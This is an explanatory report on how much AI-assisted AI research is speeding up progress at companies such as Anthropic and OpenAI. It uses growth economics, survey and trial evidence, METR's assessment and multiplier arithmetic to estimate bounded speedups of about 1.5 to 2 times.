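# How much a moderate AI research speedup matters for economic growth, competition and safety planning

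## What a bounded research speedup is and the growth economics needed to value it

An AI research speedup is the increase in the pace of AI research that comes from using AI systems to help build better ones. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and many estimates of the resulting speedup fall between 1.5 and 3 times. Much of the debate concerns speedups that keep growing because each gain helps produce the next. A speedup that stays at two times is more modest, and its value is harder to judge than it may seem.

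A large increase in research effort does not necessarily speed up growth. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years, as Charles Jones (2021) notes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, even though the number of researchers has risen many times over since the 1930s. Similarly, progress in computer chips has not accelerated, even though Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. How much doubling research speed would accelerate progress in AI depends on what exactly has doubled and how fast new ideas get harder to find.

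### What the multiplier multiplies

A multiplier, written m, is how many times faster something goes with AI than it would with the same people and computers but no AI tools. This hypothetical comparison differs from a comparison with the past. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) put the AI company Anthropic's pace at around twice that of a year earlier, but a company that adds computers during the year would speed up even if its AI tools stayed the same. Tadepalli (2026) makes this objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

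The "something" varies too, and three different quantities go by the name of speedup.

Labour uplift (u) is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' own work, as if each working day held u times as many hours. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls this "serial" uplift, as distinct from "parallel" uplift, in which AI is as useful as having u times as many researchers. Ten people at double speed will usually get further than twenty at normal speed, because the twenty have to divide the work and will sometimes duplicate it.

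The software progress multiplier is the factor by which improvements in algorithms and training methods arrive faster. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define it by comparing progress with and without AI, assuming no large increase in computing power in either case. If one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier is normally smaller than the labour uplift because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and speeding up their labour does not speed up the experiments.

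The overall progress multiplier is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster, counting both software and computing power. For a forecasting exercise, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration using the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. If software and hardware each contribute half of a normal year's progress, doubling the pace of software alone makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. So a company might truthfully report a speedup of 3 for its staff, 2 for its software and 1.5 for its overall AI progress in the same month.

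### Bounded and self-reinforcing speedups

A speedup is bounded if the multiplier settles at a roughly constant value. A baseline year is the amount of AI progress that one calendar year brought before AI assistance mattered. If the overall progress multiplier stays at 2, five calendar years deliver ten baseline years of progress, and AI's lead over its old path grows by one baseline year every calendar year. If the pace instead doubles for only one year and then drops back, the lead stays at one baseline year.

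In a self-reinforcing speedup, the multiplier keeps rising, say from 2 to 3 to 5, because each better AI system does more of the work on its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes this as one possible result of AI improving AI. It also allows for cases where the process only raises the speed of progress by some multiple, or where the gains soon fade.

The main reason to expect a bound is bottlenecks, which are steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit how fast the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent coding and half waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that codes ten times faster cuts the project to 55 days, a speedup of about 1.8. An AI that codes instantly cuts it to 50 days, a speedup of 2, which is the most that faster coding can achieve. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the same point about whole economies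 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They call the slow steps "weak links", and in their model total output stays finite even when output on every other task is unlimited.

The research steps that stay slow differ between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the gain in any field as depending on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. For AI research, Chan and colleagues list limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that take time regardless of the researchers' ability. They also list diminishing returns to research itself. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* uses the phrase "bounded impact on research output" for the case where computing power limits research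 output.

These limits need not be permanent. If AI learned to predict experimental results well enough to skip most experiments, the 50 days of waiting would shrink and the cap would rise. "Bounded" is therefore best read as an assumption that the cap holds for a period of years.

### Total factor productivity

To connect research with living standards, economists measure total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when a country gets more out of the same workers and machines. Growth accounting is the method for finding it: take the growth of output and subtract the part that extra labour and extra capital explain, weighting each by its share of national income. Labour receives around two thirds. Suppose output grows by 2.5 per cent in a year, hours worked by 0.75 per cent and capital by 3 per cent:

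Growth from inputs = (2/3 × 0.75%) + (1/3 × 3%) = 1.5%

TFP growth = 2.5% − 1.5% = 1%

Because TFP is a remainder, it captures more than inventions. It also rises when barriers fall and talented people move into jobs that suit them better. Charles Jones provisionally attributes about 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual US TFP growth since the 1950s to such changes and the remaining 1 point to ideas. He states TFP as if all progress made workers more effective, a convention that would turn the 1 per cent in the example above into 1.5 per cent. Figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same convention.

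### The research production function

The part of TFP that comes from ideas needs its own equation, one that links research effort to the growth of knowledge:

growth of A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the existing stock of knowledge, and "growth of A" is its percentage growth per year. S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for how fast they work. δ (delta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.

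λ (lambda) captures duplicated effort, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies the same equation to AI researchers, sets λ at 3/4, and then twice the effort gives only 1.68 times the growth.

β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find, or "fishing out". If β is 3, then by the time knowledge has doubled, the same researchers produce only an eighth of the percentage growth they once did. Charles Jones gives about 3 as a rough fit for the US economy when λ is 1, and only 0.2 for computer chips. Even 0.2 adds up. Chip density doubled about twenty times between 1971 and 2010, and twenty doublings at a β of 0.2 call for 16 times the research effort to hold the pace, close to the 18 times that Bloom and colleagues measured.

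(The same equation appears in other dress. Some authors write the absolute change in A instead of its percentage growth, which turns the last exponent into 1 − β, and some call that exponent φ. A φ of −2 is a β of 3.)

This family of models can explain the puzzle about rich countries. Growth stays constant only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, so in these models the extra researchers kept growth from falling. With λ at 1 and β at 3, knowledge growth of 1 per cent a year requires research effort to grow by 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. A doubling of research speed from AI is then worth about as much as 23 years of ordinary growth in research effort. That is a large gain, but past increases of that size did not make the economy grow faster.

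The equation also shows what a self-reinforcing speedup would take. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, with values of δ, λ and β that belong to AI research. If AI systems did all the research, effort would equal computing power (C) times A, as Ord sets it out, and substituting C · A for S gives:

growth of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

With computing power fixed, growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is greater than β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes this condition as each doubling of research effort producing more than enough progress for the next doubling. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, r. Progress fades when r is below 1, holds steady at 1 and accelerates above 1. This all assumes full automation. While people still perform essential steps, research effort does not rise in proportion to A, and the loop is weaker than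 the equation implies.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect makes output permanently higher by some percentage, while a growth effect makes it grow permanently faster. Models with β above zero are called semi-endogenous, and in them a one-time rise in research effort has only a level effect. Older models set β to zero, so doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate.

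Suppose knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3, and AI doubles all research effort in the economy overnight, on top of its usual expansion. Knowledge growth jumps to 2 per cent. But because knowledge is now above its old path, ideas get harder to find sooner, and growth falls back towards 1 per cent. By Charles Jones's formula, half of the extra growth has gone after about 14 years. Knowledge ends up 26 per cent above its old path (the cube root of 2 is 1.26) and grows at 1 per cent again. The table compares this with a true growth effect, in which growth stays at 2 per cent.

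| Years after the doubling | Gain over the old path, level effect | Gain over the old path, growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 15% |
| 50 | 21% | 65% |
| 100 | 25% | 172% |
| Eventually | 26% | no limit |

The two are hard to tell apart for the first decade or so, but the difference is vast over a century, so β matters much less to someone planning for the next ten years than to someone asking about the long-run future. A level effect can also be large and long-lasting. With the chip industry's β of 0.2 instead of 3, half of the extra growth would remain after two hundred years.

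### From a speedup to its value

The overnight doubling above covered all research in the economy, but a speedup inside AI companies covers only a small part of it and reaches everyone else mainly through the AI systems those companies produce. How far the speedup reaches depends on whether AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that the whole economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Most of the gains from such a technology arise outside the industry that makes it. Firms use it to produce more, and researchers in other fields use it to make discoveries, which raises S well beyond AI.

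Putting a value on a measured speedup therefore takes several conversions. The first converts labour uplift into a software progress multiplier, and the second adds the growth of computing power to get an overall progress multiplier. Later steps convert faster AI progress into TFP, TFP into output after some delay, and output into money. The overall progress multiplier also converts baseline years directly into earlier dates, which affect the leads between rivals and the time available for safety work.

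The table below shows the arithmetic for multipliers (m) of 1.5, 2 and 3. In the middle columns, m multiplies overall progress, while in the last column it multiplies all research effort in the economy, with λ = 1 and β = 3.

| m | Calendar time per baseline year | Baseline years in five calendar years | Eventual gain in the level of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 months | 7.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 6 months | 10 | 26% |
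| 3 | 4 months | 15 | 44% |

A company that measures a labour uplift of 3 may belong in the row for 2 or 1.5 rather than the bottom row, because AI progress speeds up by less than the researchers do.

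## Finding out what has been sped up and by how much

In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff each added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software as staff had between 2021 and 2024. In a company survey that March, the median employee reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. Yet in April, as Kwa notes, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. All three figures can be true because the first measures the volume of code, the second measures people's impressions of their own work, and the third measures progress in AI itself.

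To judge a speedup claim, a reader needs to know what was measured, what it was compared with and how much of the change AI caused. The comparison is easy to overlook. Scripps News reported that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. That figure came from METR, which compared the new pace with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was unusually slow in those months, the doubling partly reflects a low baseline.

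The figures that companies can collect most easily, such as how much their researchers use AI, are the least direct measures of progress. Staff opinions, controlled trials, success rates on tasks and trends in finished models are each more direct than the one before.

### Usage and volume of work

The most detailed usage figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices the company charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been less than the total time people worked.

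OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400 in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That is about four times the August level, but research is very unlikely to have sped up by anything close to that much in two months. OpenAI named other possible reasons for the recent rise, including a shift to more expensive models and changes in how the models and the software around them behave.

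Counts of completed work measure progress slightly better than spending does. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI in August 2026 was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly, so the count alone cannot isolate the effect of AI agents.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is hard to interpret for a different reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes the warning that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa tried to work out what labour uplift it implies. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI does nothing for the other half of the job. In the simplest model, output is the square root of the code produced times the square root of everything else:

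u = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa's result depends little on how well code substitutes for the rest of the work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time to other tasks, so AI would have had to make them even faster at coding for them to produce eight times as much code.

The quality of the code matters more. AI tends to write more lines for the same job. If it writes 1.8 times as many, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is close to 2. Researchers also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand, such as a one-off tool for viewing a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagreed with some of the assumptions.

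### What researchers report about themselves

Anthropic has surveyed its staff for several generations of models. For Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), the median reported uplift was 2 and the mean was above 3 among heavy users, according to a LessWrong thread by wunan. The gap between the mean and the median suggests that a few people reported very large gains. By March 2026 the median was 4. Cotra (2026) recounts in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that in autumn, staff were informally reporting about 12 with the company's unreleased models.

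It is unclear what people mean when they say that AI makes them, for example, 4x more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one strict interpretation, a labour uplift of 4 across everything technical employees do, including meetings and thinking, and considers a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee answering a survey may mean something looser, such as how much faster AI makes the tasks they use it for.

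In May 2026, METR criticised the staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. It said the results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

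Anthropic used that survey as part of its case that the risk from automated research was very low, so it was relying on its staff to report that AI could not do certain things. Surveys can overstate or understate what AI can do. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. METR added in its updated review that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, which included the survey.

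OpenAI asked its researchers a more useful kind of question, which was what they would give up to keep their AI agents. The median answer in the November report was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its headcount. A team that would rather have 60 people with agents than 100 without values the agents at least as much as having 1.67 times the headcount (100/60). The same calculation for computing power gives 1.43. These values are much lower than the 4 or 12 that Anthropic's staff report, even though extra headcount is worth less than extra speed. The question was hypothetical, though, and put to staff at a different company, and some researchers may have imagined going back to older agents rather than working without any.

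### Controlled trials

A randomised controlled trial can measure the effect of AI without relying on people's judgement of their own speed, which may be wrong. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. It randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. AI made the developers about 20 per cent slower, although they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

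Kwa points out that part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, and Anthropic's staff in 2026 have far more practice and far better models, so the trial is no longer a good guide to the size of the gain. Its finding about self-reports remains more useful. Skilled people, asked about work they had just done, believed the tools had sped them up when they had actually been slowed down.

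In the follow-up, newer models appeared to speed developers up materially, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true gain was probably larger than in the raw data. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to speed that work up and did not want to do it by hand.

A trial can miss a large gain if developers leave out the tasks that AI would speed up most. Suppose AI would triple a developer's speed on five tasks and make no difference on five others. If she keeps the first five out of the trial, the trial will show no gain.

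METR also found that many developers now run several agents at once. A developer who works on four tasks in parallel may take longer on each than before and still finish twice as many in a day. METR concluded that its trial method had become unreliable. Even a perfect trial would measure only labour uplift on coding tasks, which excludes choosing experiments and waiting for their results.

### Success on research tasks

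A company can count how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them, instead of timing people. In its November report, OpenAI estimated the share of tasks that agents completed without human help, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

| Task length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling an agent's success rate does not double the speed of work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the average task takes 2.6 hours of human time, a speedup of 1.1 times. At 46 per cent, it takes just under 2 hours, a speedup of 1.5 times.

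OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the comparison does not isolate the improvement in the agents. The table overstates the improvement if researchers have learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, and understates it if they have grown more ambitious. Between August and mid-October, success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI had warned in September that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning made up a tiny part of its agents' output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

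On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But engineers have presumably already tuned the code for the company's real training runs, so gains there should be far smaller.

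### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is the finished models. If AI is speeding up AI research, capabilities should rise faster than they used to, whatever researchers believe about their own productivity. METR checked this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

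The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's scores on many tests into a single number. METR found that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so Anthropic now makes roughly two years of its earlier progress in one.

| Method | Pace compared with before |
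|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

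Trends that combine several companies can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it. A capability trend could speed up in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

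The index itself is another source of doubt. Calling progress "1.9 times as fast" requires a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no such scale exists for AI. A small rise in a test score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Models are also reaching the top of many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer questions that distinguish a good model from a better one. METR's testers have also found the research skills of publicly available models increasingly difficult to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and regards the link to broader ability as uncertain.

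Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

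METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The result is best treated as the judgement of well-informed outsiders, with only part of the evidence available.

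Anthropic's own estimates support the same conclusion. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates are weaker support than they appear because they draw on the same company's data.

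### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, points out that Anthropic redacted the reasons behind the 80 per cent estimate.

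The share applies to the *extra* progress, not to all of it. Of a pace of 1.9, the old pace accounts for 1 and the acceleration for 0.9:

m = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

AI makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The figure describes overall progress because the index measures finished models, and the labour uplift behind it must be considerably larger.

AI was already helping a little between March 2024 and October 2025, so the old pace was slightly faster than it would have been without AI. If it was 5 per cent faster, the multiplier is nearer 1.8.

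A larger correction may go the other way. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Tadepalli points to the compute used for experiments. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, their company has good reason to buy more computers for the tests. Tadepalli finds that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent, which would put the multiplier below 1.45.

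Tadepalli is right to exclude the extra computers, because a multiplier holds people and computers fixed. They could count in a broader estimate of AI's effect, since Anthropic might never have bought them without useful AI, and in that sense AI caused the resulting progress too. Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had an incentive to buy, but the number of extra computers has to be measured.

The table shows how the multiplier changes with both uncertain numbers.

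| Pace compared with before | AI caused 50% of the rise | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the AECI interval) | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 (AECI, main analysis) | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 (top of the AECI interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Multipliers of 1.5 and 2 fit this evidence much better than 3, which lies outside the table. This applies to October 2026. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so holding the multiplier at 1.7 beyond that month is an assumption rather than a METR measurement.

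### The case for reinforcement learning as the cause

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in November 2026. Anthropic's scores may have started rising faster because its models were getting the big jump in ability that large-scale reinforcement learning had given OpenAI's models in 2024. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. If this explanation is right, AI assistance for Anthropic's researchers accounts for much less of the change.

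The explanation fits both METR's results and the areas where progress has sped up. If OpenAI's jump fell within METR's baseline period and Anthropic's came after it, adding other companies' models should raise the old pace and shrink the apparent acceleration. This happened when METR included all developers and got 1.4. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. It saw no similar acceleration on a test that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, though it had too little earlier data to be sure.

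A gain of this kind should eventually shrink. A company can scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it uses only a small part of the company's computing power, but once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the length of task that models can complete would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That length was growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024.

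The main evidence against nostalgebraist's view comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then kept rising at the old rate. A late gain from a new training method might produce a single jump like that. The argument fails when the internal models are included, because their scores keep rising faster than the old trend. The latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

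This rules out a single jump, but not a gain that arrives over several models as Anthropic scales up reinforcement learning. The timing is still a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well inside the baseline period, so the explanation works only if most of the gain came later. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used in each part of training, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its judgment is some evidence against the explanation, although outsiders can't retrace its reasoning.

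The two explanations can both be partly right. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration in late 2025, when METR also thinks other factors mattered, and AI assistance may be sustaining it now. On present evidence, 1.7 is a reasonable central estimate, but it is more likely to be too high than too low, since Tadepalli's and nostalgebraist's objections would both lower it.

A comparison with OpenAI would do the most to narrow this down. If OpenAI's scores rose just as steeply when it scaled up reinforcement learning in 2024, with far less capable AI assistants, then little of Anthropic's acceleration needs to be attributed to help from AI. OpenAI now includes its own capabilities index among its measures of research output. Anthropic could publish how much compute it used for reinforcement learning and for experiments in each quarter. It could also report separate scores for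 tasks that computers can check automatically and tasks they can't, because faster researchers should improve both, while reinforcement learning should mostly improve the first.

Data from 2027 will also help. If the acceleration is a late gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should fall back during that year even as its AI assistants improve. The cleanest test would be to take AI agents away from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and measure how much less those teams achieve. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to that, and METR had trouble getting even volunteers to give up AI for single tasks.

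### A checklist for speedup claims

- What did someone measure: AI usage, opinions, time on tasks, success rates or the abilities of finished models?
- Does the number describe labour uplift, software progress or overall progress?
- Is the comparison with an earlier period or with the same people and computers without AI? If it is with an earlier period, was progress unusually slow then?
- What else changed, such as computing power, training methods or the kinds of task that people give to AI?
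- Which people, tasks or models are missing from the data, and would they raise or lower the result?
- How much of the *extra* progress did AI cause, and can anyone outside the company check?

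## Converting faster researchers into faster AI progress

If AI doubles the speed at which researchers work, AI capabilities improve only about 1.2 times as fast. For capabilities to improve twice as fast, researchers would have to work about nine times as fast. Both figures come from a short calculation that accounts for the computing power needed to train models and to run experiments, neither of which AI tools directly increase.

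### The two-step conversion

The first step allows for training compute. Write σ for the share of normal progress that comes from software instead. If software progress speeds up while training compute keeps growing at its usual rate:

overall multiplier = (1 − σ) + σ × software multiplier

With σ at 0.5, tripling the pace of software gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The second step allows for experiments. The simplest model of how researchers and computers combine is the Cobb–Douglas function, which multiplies the two inputs after raising each to a power:

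pace of software progress = labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

The powers add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If labour speeds up by a factor of u and experiment compute stays on its old path, only the first term changes:

software multiplier = u^α

α is the weight of labour relative to computing power. When α is 0.5, the software multiplier is the square root of the labour uplift, so researchers must work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress. The table applies both steps with σ and α both set to 0.5.

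| Labour uplift (u) | Software multiplier | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 | 5 | 3 |

For small gains, the overall gain is roughly σ × α, or a quarter, of the gain in labour. A labour uplift of 1.7 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.15. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They read METR's findings as an overall multiplier of 1.7, which they call "a much bigger deal" than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

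### Evidence for the two weights

Growth rates give a rough value for σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that software efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. Software and computing power multiply each other, so their shares depend on the logarithms of these rates. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software's share is 0.42 when software efficiency grows 3-fold and 0.60 when it grows 10-fold. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, uses two thirds.

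The evidence on α is weaker. A company that spends efficiently should divide its money between inputs in proportion to their contributions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would make α about 0.33.

OpenAI's November survey provides another estimate of α. In it, AI agents were worth 30 per cent of a team's computing power or 40 per cent of its headcount. If losing either would hurt equally, then 0.7^(1 − α) = 0.6^α, and α is 0.41. This is probably a little low here because it concerns headcount rather than speed. Greenblatt prefers 0.55 but finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible.

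Even with that range, a measured labour uplift gives a fairly good idea of overall progress, but the uplift behind a measured pace of progress remains very uncertain. With σ at 0.5, a labour uplift of 2 multiplies the pace of overall progress by between 1.12 and 1.31, whereas doubling that pace could require an uplift of anywhere from 4.8 to 39.

This uncertainty may explain a disagreement in April 2026. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of 4 in a survey, which suggests that an uplift of about 40 would be needed. Greenblatt was very sceptical, estimated that 5.3 would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8. A labour weight of 0.3 gives 39, so Anthropic may give computing power more weight than Greenblatt does. Or it may not have meant its survey figure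 as a true labour uplift, as Greenblatt also suggests.

Some estimates differ only because some include the growth of training compute and others don't. Using Greenblatt's value of α, Kwa expects research and development to go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5. This covers only labour and experiments. Including compute growth raises the uplift needed for a twofold speedup to 5.3, which is Greenblatt's figure. Similarly, Kwa's uplift of 2.8 gives a multiplier of 1.77 for software, but only about 1.5 for overall progress with Greenblatt's weights.

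### Working back from a doubling

Cotra starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and works backwards to estimate the labour uplift. She estimates that software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then treats labour and experiment compute as equally important and squares the range, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

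Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring people and adding computers at a steady rate. Hiring has not accelerated, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift must be about 10 after several months, though she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

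A rough calculation shows the size of this last adjustment. Suppose research effort, counting both staff and experiments, normally has to triple every year to keep software progress steady, which is the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues assume. If AI has put software one month ahead of its old path, research is as hard as it would otherwise have been a month later, and effort must be about 10 per cent higher to compensate. AI supplies this increase through labour alone, which has a weight of 0.5, so the required uplift rises by 20 per cent. A three-month lead raises it by 73 per cent, from the 5.8 in the table to 10.

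The adjustment grows quickly. A full year with an overall multiplier of 1.7 would put software about 17 months ahead and require an uplift of more than 100, and nobody reports one that large. If 1.7 is right for October 2026, then either AI's contribution became that large only recently or the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than assumed here. The first possibility fits METR's view that other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

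Lifland and colleagues consider a path on which AI's effect on overall progress rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. If it rose steadily, software gained a lead of about five months during that period, and the required uplift is now about 15.

Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. This is weak support, because staff reports have been well above outside estimates before. In April, when the survey median was 4, Greenblatt's best guess at the true uplift was about 1.55. If staff overstate the uplift by the same proportion now, the true figure is about 4.7. That would give an overall multiplier of at most 1.6, and less once the easy ideas are used up.

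### When computing power sets a ceiling

The Cobb–Douglas function puts no upper limit on the speedup in software progress. If researchers work a million times as fast, software progress speeds up a thousandfold, even with the same computers. That is hard to believe if researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work.

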